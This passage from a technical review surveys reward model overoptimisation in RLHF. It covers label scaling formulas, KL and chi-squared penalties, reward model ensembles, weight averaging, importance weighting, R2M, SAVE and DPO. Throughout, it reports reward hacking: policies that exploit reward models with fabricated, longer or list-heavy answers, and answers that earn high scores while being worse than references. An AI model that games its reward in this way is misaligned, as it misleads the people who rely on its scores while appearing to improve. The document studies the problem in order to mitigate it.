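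Researchers can also check a reward model without a simulated labeller by splitting the human comparisons in two. In an experiment Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained one reward model on each half and used only one to train the policy. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. This test probably detects overoptimisation late, because reward models trained on similar labels are likely to share some mistakes.

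Choi and colleagues made the most precise comparison with human ratings, but only for very small amounts of drift. They took existing summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and gave more weight to those with higher proxy scores. They used 30% of the items to predict how the average human rating of the rest would change. For summaries, when one rater's scores served as the proxy and the other raters were the judges, the average gain was 0.215 and the average prediction error was 0.017. Leaving out the B term nearly doubled the error.

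These predictions covered KL divergences only up to 0.10 nats, while choosing the better of two answers normally produces a divergence of 0.19. They therefore support the theory of how the curve begins but do not test where it peaks. Choi and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on preferences and measured its gains with a separate reward model. The gains were about half of what the theory's ideal policy would have achieved at the same KL divergence, so real training may gain less from the same drift than the formulas assume.

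### Newer models and other training methods

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the simulated results with different, open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a gold model trained on human preferences and reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. Overoptimisation appeared with both best-of-n sampling and PPO.

This decline in quality also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons, with a reward implicit in the policy's own probabilities. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this method and its relatives deteriorate similarly at higher KL divergences. The policy still learns from a limited set of comparisons and can drift away from it.

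Some newer reward models stay accurate for longer. In the previous section's mathematics experiment, the judge stayed about equally accurate throughout training, although that run may have been too short for answer quality to peak.

The simulations have also grown. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, and drew up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. For all three proxy sizes, the best gold reward they could reach rose slowly with the number of comparisons. They tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, but they did not train a policy or use human labels. The evidence from people therefore still comes mainly from older and smaller models, and it supports the shape of the curves much better than it supports any particular KL divergence as safe.

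## How much do more labels and larger models help?

Gao and colleagues found a formula for how the reward model's size affects answer quality, but no equally clean formula for the effect of the number of comparison labels. Developers therefore can't use their curves to predict how much another million labels would improve answer quality.

Aouad and colleagues derived such a formula in September 2026. Suppose the reward model learns from M comparisons, and the policy may move at most K nats from the reference policy. Then

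mean gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The gain is the improvement over the reference policy's average, and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible answers. The smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) limits the gain, so the constraint can be either the permitted drift or the amount of data.

The formula comes from the simplified model in the previous section, where true rewards are independent and normally distributed, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If p is 1, every labelled answer could serve as a reply to every prompt. If p is 0.01, only one in a hundred could. So p represents how well labels on some prompts carry over to others. The table gives the ceiling when K is large enough not to affect it.

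| Comparisons | Ceiling with p = 1 | Ceiling with p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 2.5σ |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 3.9σ |
| 1 million | 5.4σ | 4.5σ |
| 1 billion | 6.5σ | 5.8σ |

When p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 38%, and going from a million to a billion raises it by another 21%. When p is 0.01, the ceiling is lower, but going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by 80%.

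### Why more comparisons add so little

The proof derives one limit from the drift and another from the data. The limit from the drift starts with a general inequality. For any quantity f and any two probability distributions P and Q,

mean of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(mean of exp(f) under Q)

Let P describe the trained policy's choices and Q the reference policy's. Take f = t · (reward − μ), where μ is the average reward and t is any positive number. The reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its reward is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

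gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), the limit given in the previous section. Doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence because very good answers are so rare under the reference policy.

The limit from the data depends on how many answers the labels cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Because the rewards are independent, the labels reveal nothing about any other answer, so choosing an unlabelled one gains nothing on average. Even a policy that knew the exact reward of every labelled answer could do no better than choose the best relevant one, or an average answer if none of them beat the average. Call the resulting gain Z. On average, at most 2pM labelled answers are relevant, and exp(tZ) is no larger than 1 plus the sum of exp(t · (reward − μ)) over those answers. Therefore

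mean of exp(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, t times the mean of Z is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side, which gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). More labels help because they let the policy choose from more answers, but the best of n normal draws improves very slowly as n grows.

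Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset that comes fairly close to the ceiling. With M comparisons, they take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once. With p at 1 and no noise, a thousand comparisons fully rank 44 answers, and the best is on average 2.2σ above the mean. A million comparisons rank 1,414 answers, and the best is about 3.3σ above. For very large datasets, the ceiling is at most √2 times what this method achieves. This holds with noisy labels too, because each answer takes part in so many comparisons that the errors average out.

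### How far should the policy drift?

The formula implies that K should grow like log(pM). If K is smaller than this, the policy can't make full use of the labels. Increasing K further doesn't raise the ceiling, and the extra drift risks overoptimisation. When p is 1, the two limits meet at 7.6 nats for a thousand comparisons and 14.5 nats for a million, so each doubling of the data justifies about 0.7 more nats. Doubling n in best-of-n sampling adds about the same amount, so a developer who doubles the number of labels can roughly double n.

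The theorem offers advice on how the KL divergence should grow, but its absolute values are not usable settings, because nobody knows p for a real dataset and the right KL divergence also depends on the training method. The theorem also doesn't predict a fall in quality. Its ideal reward model scores each answer at its expected true reward given the labels, and maximising that score never makes answers worse on average. The falls that researchers observe must come from reward models that make poorer use of their data.

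### Does the formula fit trained reward models?

To test the effect of M, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot site and drew 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, making 300 pairs per prompt. The 70-billion-parameter gold model from the previous section chose the better answer in each pair. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then used them to select answers to 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest gold reward each reward model reached at any n and fitted four curves to the results.

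The table gives R², the share of variation each curve explains, for best-of-n sampling. In the noisy setting, the labeller sampled each label using Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed about a third of the labels.

| Reward model and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
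| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They don't settle whether √(log M) is better than a plain logarithm. The plain logarithm fits about as well for the smallest reward model, but √(log M) fits significantly better for the larger reward models with exact labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range and separate beyond it. If both passed through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the plain logarithm would predict a third more improvement than √(log M) between 300,000 and a billion.

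The experiment used no human labels or reinforcement learning run, and it fixed the pairs in advance, as the theorem requires. On the four prompts the researchers examined, the simulated rewards were not quite normally distributed, with a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Every test answer was also new, although in the theory labels give no information about new answers. The good fit therefore supports the shape of the formula more than the mechanism in its proof.

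The researchers enlarged the dataset from two prompts to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each prompt, so the curve shows how much labels on new prompts help. More labels on the same prompts may help less.

### Does the policy improve as everything grows?

In an earlier and broader study, *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested that possibility directly by training reward models to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems. They either used more of their 11,000 problems or collected more solutions to each, up to 40. For datasets of the same size, more problems gave better reward models than more solutions per problem.

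They also trained more than 20 policies and found that larger ones gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. The gain also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so having a reward model smaller than the policy wasn't the only cause. Larger policies also start from better answers, which leaves less room to improve. Gao and colleagues had seen a similar difference between their two policy sizes.

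A larger reward model helped a little on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The starting model averaged 50.7 on five such tests. PPO training with four answers per prompt raised the average to 52.3 using a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 53.5 using a 32-billion-parameter one. With 16 answers per prompt, the averages were 53.0 and 53.6. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model did better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted the noise in human preferences.

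During training on more than 200,000 prompts, the proxy reward kept rising while the test scores levelled off early. An inaccurate reward model could be part of the cause. However, using the same reward models to pick the best of several answers improved the scores much more than policy training did. The reward models were therefore accurate enough to select better answers than the trained policies produced, so some of the shortfall came from the policy training itself.

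The study is mainly evidence about reasoning, because about 60% of its data was mathematics and code, where the labels recorded whether a solution was correct. The other 40% was general chat. The full procedure gave diminishing returns on these tasks, but the study can't separate the value of human preference labels from that of answer checking.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same levelling-off at ByteDance, where increasing the number of training prompts from one million to six million brought no improvement. The reward model compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer, and it rated the policy's answer higher on about 90% of the new prompts. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the references and had earned their scores by exploiting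 the reward model.

They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, which left less room for such exploits. Keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results. Selecting prompts this way and training on mathematics and code first raised the larger model's overall score from 49.7 to 50.8 on the researchers' own tests and from 64.4 to 67.6 in human evaluations.

### Do reward models improve with more data?

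Shen and colleagues added prompts for the policy, which provide more training against the reward model but no new information about what people want. Two other projects from 2025 greatly increased the number of labels.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes on StackExchange as a free substitute for commissioned labels. They built 15 million pairs from answers with different vote totals and trained reward models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. On tests with planted errors or irrelevant answers, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On the six tests whose questions had a correct answer, the smallest model improved on none with more data, the middle one improved slightly on two, and the largest improved on all six.

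On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no improvement at any model size. The researchers suspected a difference in style, because their models relied less on length as training went on, while many voters and AI judges like long answers. Early in training, the models identified the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. Most later progress came from pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

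When Wang and colleagues corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests, but more data still didn't help. Style cannot be the whole explanation, because the loss didn't fall on expert labels either, and correcting for style barely changed those results.

Training on the forum data first still helped models that were later trained on commissioned labels. On a test of judging code, it raised the 72-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 60.8% to 69.3% when the later training used 7,000 comparisons, but only from 72.2% to 73.5% when it used 800,000. Cheap forum votes can therefore replace some expensive labels, mostly when a developer has few of the expensive ones.

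Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million existing preference pairs, most of them labelled by machines, and kept 26 million after checking. In an early version, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model, whereas adding checked pairs kept improving the results. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

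Human checking improved scores more than checking by language models alone, although people checked only a small share of the data. In the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average test score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The guidelines and tools people had also mattered. In another test, the starting model scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised its score to 71.4, while labels from people who also had detailed guidelines, search engines and AI assistants raised it to 74.2.

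Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on many of the pairs they had rejected and added them back, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the rejected pairs must therefore have been labeled backwards. Errors that consistent would not average out in a larger dataset, which helps explain why adding the unchecked pairs did not improve results.

### Which results conflict?

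Better scores for reward models are compatible with disappointing gains for policies, because the studies measured different things. Hou and colleagues measured how much a policy improved, while the two large-data projects mostly measured how often a reward model agreed with held-out labels. The formula also predicts diminishing returns. Growth like √(log M) never stops, but it soon looks flat on a graph with a linear axis.

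The findings conflict more on subjective preference. Wang and colleagues found no benefit from more data, while Liu and colleagues reached 77.3% on a test built from votes on Chatbot Arena. The 72-billion-parameter forum model reached only 68.9% on that test, even after further training on 800,000 pairs, although the two papers scored it slightly differently. Much of the gap probably comes from the source of the labels. Forum votes reflect one community's taste, and the checked data came from more than 40 sources, some of which may resemble the test more closely.

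The results on larger reward models are also mixed. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used AI judges of different sizes to train policies to write stories. A simulated labeller with 32 billion parameters supplied the judges' training labels and rated the stories. With judges that gave only a verdict, a 4-billion-parameter policy earned ratings of 1467, 1513 and 1630 as the judge grew from 4 billion to 8 billion to 14 billion parameters. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the policy trained with the largest judge would win about 72% of comparisons with the one trained with the smallest.

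This is hard to reconcile with the AlignBench result, since story writing is also a matter of taste. One possible reason for the difference is that the simulated labeller is more consistent than people, so a larger judge had less noise to fit. The ratings may also overstate how good the largest judges are. Raychev and colleagues asked a different AI judge to compare stories from policies trained with two kinds of judge, and it preferred stories from the kind that the simulated labeller favoured in only 42 of 80 cases. Also, 94% of one highly rated policy's stories had the same opening line.

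The same experiments add to the evidence that a reward model's test accuracy does not reliably predict how good a policy it will train. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced a policy with a lower peak rating. One judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

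### Which pairs should people label?

The formula assumes that someone chooses all the pairs before seeing any labels. Using earlier labels to choose later pairs can do better. With p at 1 and no noise, a knockout tournament finds the best of 1,000,001 answers in a million comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one answer. The best of that many is about 4.9σ above the mean, compared with 3.3σ for the best of the 1,414 answers that the fixed design ranks. But real labels are noisy, and one mistake could eliminate the best answer.

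Researchers disagree about which pairs are most worth labelling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends pairs with nearly equal rewards because they are the most ambiguous. The Bradley–Terry model supports this, because if a labeller prefers one answer with probability q, one label provides q(1 − q) information about the gap between the scores. This is 0.25 for an even pair but about 0.01 when q is 99%, so a label on the even pair provides about 25 times as much information.

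A reward model can predict a 50% chance that one answer is preferred to another either because it has learned that they are equally good or because it hasn't learned which is better. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by adding 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which makes its own prediction. If all 100 predict 50%, their variance is zero. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is right.

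Their method draws 16 answers to each prompt and sends the pair with the highest variance for labelling. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The method chose "positive" and "Neutral" over "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the trained policy matched one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. Choosing informative pairs accounts for only part of this reduction in labels, because labelling the current policy's answers throughout training also contributed.

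Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels chosen this way would match a billion ordinary ones. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the tenfold saving, because the projection extends the curve for ordinary training to 5,000 times the largest dataset they used. The labels also came from a simulated labeller.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) recommend nearly the opposite of choosing close pairs. They drew answers from 30 language models, used another model as the labeller, and compared nine ways of choosing pairs. The table shows how much a policy trained by direct preference optimisation and a reward model each improved over the starting model, on separate sets of tests.

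| How the pairs were chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model's answer over a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, without labelling | +0.137 | +0.100 |

A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with a large predicted gap in quality beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full original dataset. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a clear difference in quality gives the policy a cleaner signal than two good answers of similar quality.

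The method in the last row, which used no labels, did best for the policy and worst for the reward model. Much of the policy's improvement may therefore have come from imitating strong models' answers, which requires little knowledge of people's preferences. The right-hand column matters more to a developer who wants a reward model, and there, choosing the most uncertain pairs was not significantly better than choosing at random.

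Liu and colleagues tested the reward model on pairs that people had checked, then chose new pairs to label by searching the unchecked data for ones similar to those the model got wrong or was unsure about. This method doesn't need extra networks to estimate uncertainty, and it can catch confident errors, which a search for uncertain pairs would miss. But it finds only the kinds of error that already appear in the human-checked set, so it would miss a flaw that emerges later in policy training.

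## Can training be kept where the reward model is reliable?

Several remedies for overoptimisation need no new human labels, so they have to make better use of the comparisons a developer already has. Developers can limit how far the policy moves, discount scores on which reward models disagree, adjust the reward model as the policy changes, or train the policy without a separate reward model.

### What does the KL penalty achieve?

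Gao and colleagues repeated their simulation with KL penalties of different strengths. When policies had moved equally far, as measured by KL divergence, penalised runs reached a higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones, but their gold reward was not measurably better. A stronger penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, which a developer could also reach by stopping an unpenalised run sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

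Neither method shows where the peak is, so a developer without fresh human ratings has to guess. A cautious guess limits how much the policy improves. In the simulations by Coste and colleagues, a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation of a single reward model also prevented much of the improvement.

A formula from Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, shows why. For the best policy under the penalty, log(π\*/π₀) equals r/β minus a constant. Averaging this over the trained policy's answers, and subtracting its average over the reference policy's answers, gives

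gain in mean proxy reward = β · (KL(π\* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π\*))

The second divergence is the same measure taken in the other direction. In the earlier three-answer example with β at 0.5, the two divergences are 5.8 and 2.6 nats, so the gain is 0.5 × (5.8 + 2.6) = 4.2, which matches the rise in proxy reward from 0.30 to 4.51. If the policy can't change, it gains no reward, even with a perfect reward model. The penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones because it depends only on probabilities, not on whether the scores are right.

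Real training also drifts further than necessary for the reward it gets. On safety and summarisation tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO and two other training methods fell well short. A better algorithm could therefore reach the same reward with less drift. But the penalised runs in the older experiment also got more proxy reward per nat, and their answers were no better.

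### Would another measure of distance work better?

KL divergence is a crude measure of whether a policy has moved to where the reward model is unreliable. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting quality, and that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while barely increasing it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. They then prove that a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward.

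A short argument shows where χ² comes from. Rescale both rewards so that they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the reference policy's answers, and call their correlation ρ. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus an error with variance 1 − ρ². The trained policy's mean error is the reference policy's average of (π/π₀ − 1) · error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't exceed √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), where χ² is the reference policy's average of (π/π₀ − 1)². Therefore

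mean true reward ≥ (mean proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.89. When β is 2, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.08 on the original scale, and the actual gain is 0.09. When β is 0.5, the bound doesn't guarantee any gain, and the true reward collapses.

The two divergences differ most when a rare answer becomes common. Between those two settings, the KL divergence rises from 0.04 to 5.8 nats, a factor of about 130, while the χ² divergence rises from 0.14 to 779, a factor of more than 5,000. The best policy also differs. Under a KL penalty, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score, but under a χ² penalty it grows only linearly. At its best strength, the χ² penalty gives a mean true reward of 0.95 in the example, and the fabricated answer has a probability of 1.6%. The best KL penalty gives a mean true reward of about 0.40.

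The example makes the χ² penalty look better than it is in general, because the rare, high-scoring answer is a bad one. Any measure of distance penalizes a rare answer equally whether it is good or bad. If that answer had deserved its score of 5, the mean true reward would have been about 1.07 under the same χ² penalty, compared with 4.51 under a KL penalty with β at 0.5.

Laidlaw and colleagues also make the penalty compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, whereas the usual penalty compares only the probabilities of their actions. This matters for agents, since one unusual action can lead to a long series of unfamiliar situations. For a single answer scored as a whole, the only practical change is from KL to χ². They estimate the new divergence with a second network that learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. They tested the method on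 RLHF and on simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and it achieved a higher true reward than the usual kind of penalty in every case.

A developer has to know the correlation between the proxy and the true reward to set the penalty from the theory, and estimating that correlation takes human judgements. The guarantee is also only a minimum, so it gives little indication of how good the policy could become.

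### Can a group of reward models catch one another's mistakes?

Another approach is to train several reward models and discount answers on which they disagree. Suppose five reward models score two answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 5.0 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.5 | 1.5 |

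One inflated score is enough to give answer A the higher mean. Answer B scores higher if the developer uses the minimum or penalises the variance, because both rules lower the scores of answers on which the reward models disagree.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with a simulated labeller. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which sets the last layer's starting values and the order of the data. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, using the minimum or the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation even when a quarter of the labels were wrong, but taking the mean did not prevent it with those noisy labels. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

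Under PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a strength of 0.01 removed it with almost no loss of quality, whereas a single reward model needed a strength of 0.2. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further before its answers got worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from 16 answers more than half the time.

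This variety made ensembles more useful. In best-of-n sampling on a summarisation task, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the reference policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs raised it to 90%. However, few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times.

Even that ensemble failed when its members shared an error. Lists made up roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in one dataset, so the labels did not obviously favour them. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers contained lists. Summaries doubled in length, while policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The members of each ensemble rewarded the same habits, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

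Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but can be overconfident far from it. Reward models that learned the same rule from the same comparisons tend to extend it in the same way. The 100 small networks that Asghari and colleagues used to choose pairs for labelling could also have this problem.

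The evaluator can also share these errors. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the trained policies with both a larger reward model fitted to the same preference data and a general language model that had not seen those data. The general model detected more overoptimisation. The simulated labeller in the more optimistic experiment might have missed some errors for a similar reason.

More recently, Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that training against the average of many reward models approaches the result of training against the true reward, provided their errors are unbiased. Suppose each reward model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent, normally distributed part with a standard deviation of one. With β at 0.5, the independent part of a single reward model's error multiplies an answer's weight in the best policy by 7.4 on average. Averaging five reward models reduces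 this to 1.5, and averaging 100 reduces it to 1.02. But if all the reward models overrate an answer by two points, its weight is 55 times too large however many are averaged.

### Does averaging weights give the same protection?

Scoring an answer with an ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computing as scoring it with one. Weight averaging avoids this by fine-tuning several copies of one model and averaging their parameters into a single network. If the copies' parameters stay close together, the network's output changes almost linearly between them, so the averaged network's score is close to the average of their scores.

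Averaging several reward models into one cancels some of their independent errors, and the result takes no more compute to run than a single model. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averages policies rather than reward models, suggests that reduced variance is one reason its averaged models sometimes beat models trained directly on the combined reward.

But the averaged network gives only one score, so a developer can't take the minimum or penalise disagreement. The copies also need a common starting point, which rules out the more varied ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. They note that later work on weight averaging used only copies of the same pretrained model. Weight averaging should make random errors smaller, but it can't remove an error that all the copies share.

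### Can old comparisons say more about new answers?

Instead of holding the policy near the old data, a developer can refit the reward model to suit the policy's current answers. Ackermann and colleagues do this with importance weighting, which gives each old comparison a weight equal to

(π(A) / π₀(A)) · (π(B) / π₀(B))

where A and B are the two answers, π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote them. If training has made A eight times as likely and B half as likely, the pair counts four times as much as before. With enough data, the weighted comparisons give the same reward model as labelling the current policy's answers would. This helps a reward model that is too simple to be right everywhere, because it concentrates its accuracy on answers the policy now writes.

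The method alternates between training the policy and refitting the reward model. After 100,000 answers, Ackermann and colleagues recompute the weights and retrain the reward model. They also start measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy, because the new reward model should be most accurate near it.

In a summarisation test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, summaries from ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, according to the gold model. One round of refitting raised this to 71.4%, and a second raised it to 73.6%. In a chatbot test with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the rate rose less, from 66.1% to 69.5%.

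Most of the improvement may come from moving the starting point of the KL penalty rather than from the weights. In a separate single run, PPO scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the starting point while keeping the original reward model raised the score to 67.5%, about eight of the 12 points gained. The comparison didn't include a reward model retrained without weights, so retraining itself could explain part of the rest.

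The weights were also almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001 so that a few huge weights would not dominate the data. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014. A weighted dataset is worth some number of equally weighted comparisons, and a standard estimate of that number is the dataset's size divided by the average squared weight. If the policy has moved by K nats, that average is at least exp(2K). At 2 nats, 100,000 comparisons are worth at most about 1,800, and at 8 nats they are worth less than one.

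Importance weighting adds no information about people's preferences. It can give more weight to old comparisons that have become more relevant, but if labellers never saw an answer with invented sources, the data has no comparison of that kind to reweight.

### Can the policy's internal states improve its reward model?

In January 2026, Huang and colleagues introduced R2M, a method that gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes an answer. They found that pairs of answers with different preference labels had less similar hidden states than pairs with the same label, especially in the deeper layers. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information relevant to quality.

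R2M adds a small component to the reward model that combines the reward model's representation of each answer with the policy's hidden states. The policy generates a group of answers and is trained on the resulting scores. R2M then updates the new component and the final scoring layer, treating the highest-scoring answer in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Another term in the loss widens the differences between scores, which otherwise shrink as the policy's answers become more alike.

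The table shows an 8-billion-parameter policy's win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares its answers with another model's. The rates are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward model used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28.4% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own rankings | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 78.6%. The hidden states contributed, since replacing them with noise removed the benefit.

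The new information probably comes from the pretraining of the policy, a second language model that may represent features of an answer that the reward model misses. But the preference labels come from the reward model's scores, so if the reward model ranks a fabricated answer first, the update treats that answer as the preferred one. R2M also lets training raise the score by changing the policy's hidden states as well as its answers. There is little human evidence, because an AI judge produced the main results.

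### Can a reward model learn from its own scores?

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that updates the reward model from its own scores without using hidden states. SAVE adds a component that predicts the average score the current policy will get on a prompt. It treats answers that score above the prediction as good examples and those below it as bad ones. It drops answers close to the prediction, more strictly at the start of training than at the end, then trains the reward model to separate the two groups.

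They started with a 3-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork project and measured its average accuracy on six tests, using answers from a 4-billion-parameter policy:

| Update | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| More training on existing preference data | 76.4% |
| Highest against lowest score | 76.1% |
| SAVE without further policy training | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, as R2M does, barely helped here. Wang and colleagues explain that this method forces their scores apart even when the answers are equally good, so the reward model learns from superficial differences. SAVE's larger gain depended partly on continuing to train the policy, which suggests that answers from the changing policy are useful training data.

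Training against the improved reward model also produced a slightly better policy. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 51.7% with the original reward model to 54.2% with a fresh policy trained against the improved one. In the same tests, R2M raised the rate only to 52.0%. With a smaller policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted rate from 16.3% to 17.5% but lowered the unadjusted rate from 24.4% to 21.1%. R2M's results here are much weaker than in its original experiments, although those used different models and a different judge.

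Training a reward model on its own scores can make it more consistent. If it usually ranks clear explanations above confusing ones, the update may correct a few cases where it doesn't. But this training cannot reveal a preference that the model has learned wrongly. Filtering out scores near the average removes doubtful labels, but not wrong labels with extreme scores. In the three-answer example, the fabricated answer scores far above the average, so SAVE would treat it as a good one.

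Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they used models of only 3 to 4 billion parameters, that they relied on automatic tests and AI judges, and that studies of human preferences are still needed. The average gain of 1.3 points is useful, but it doesn't show that a reward model can correct its own blind spots over a long training run.

### Does removing the reward model remove the problem?

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proposed training the policy on the comparisons themselves. The method, known as DPO, follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which also gives the reward in terms of that policy:

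r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the term with Z cancels. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, this leaves

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)))))

DPO minimises −log P over the labelled pairs, so developers don't have to train a separate reward model or sample new answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler and more stable than standard RLHF.

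The drift can still be large. In the first section, a score gap of 1.5 corresponded to an 82% chance that a labeller would choose A. With β at 0.1, DPO reproduces that prediction only if training multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 3.3 million.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on summarisation, using policies with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, policies often did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also fitted these win rates well.

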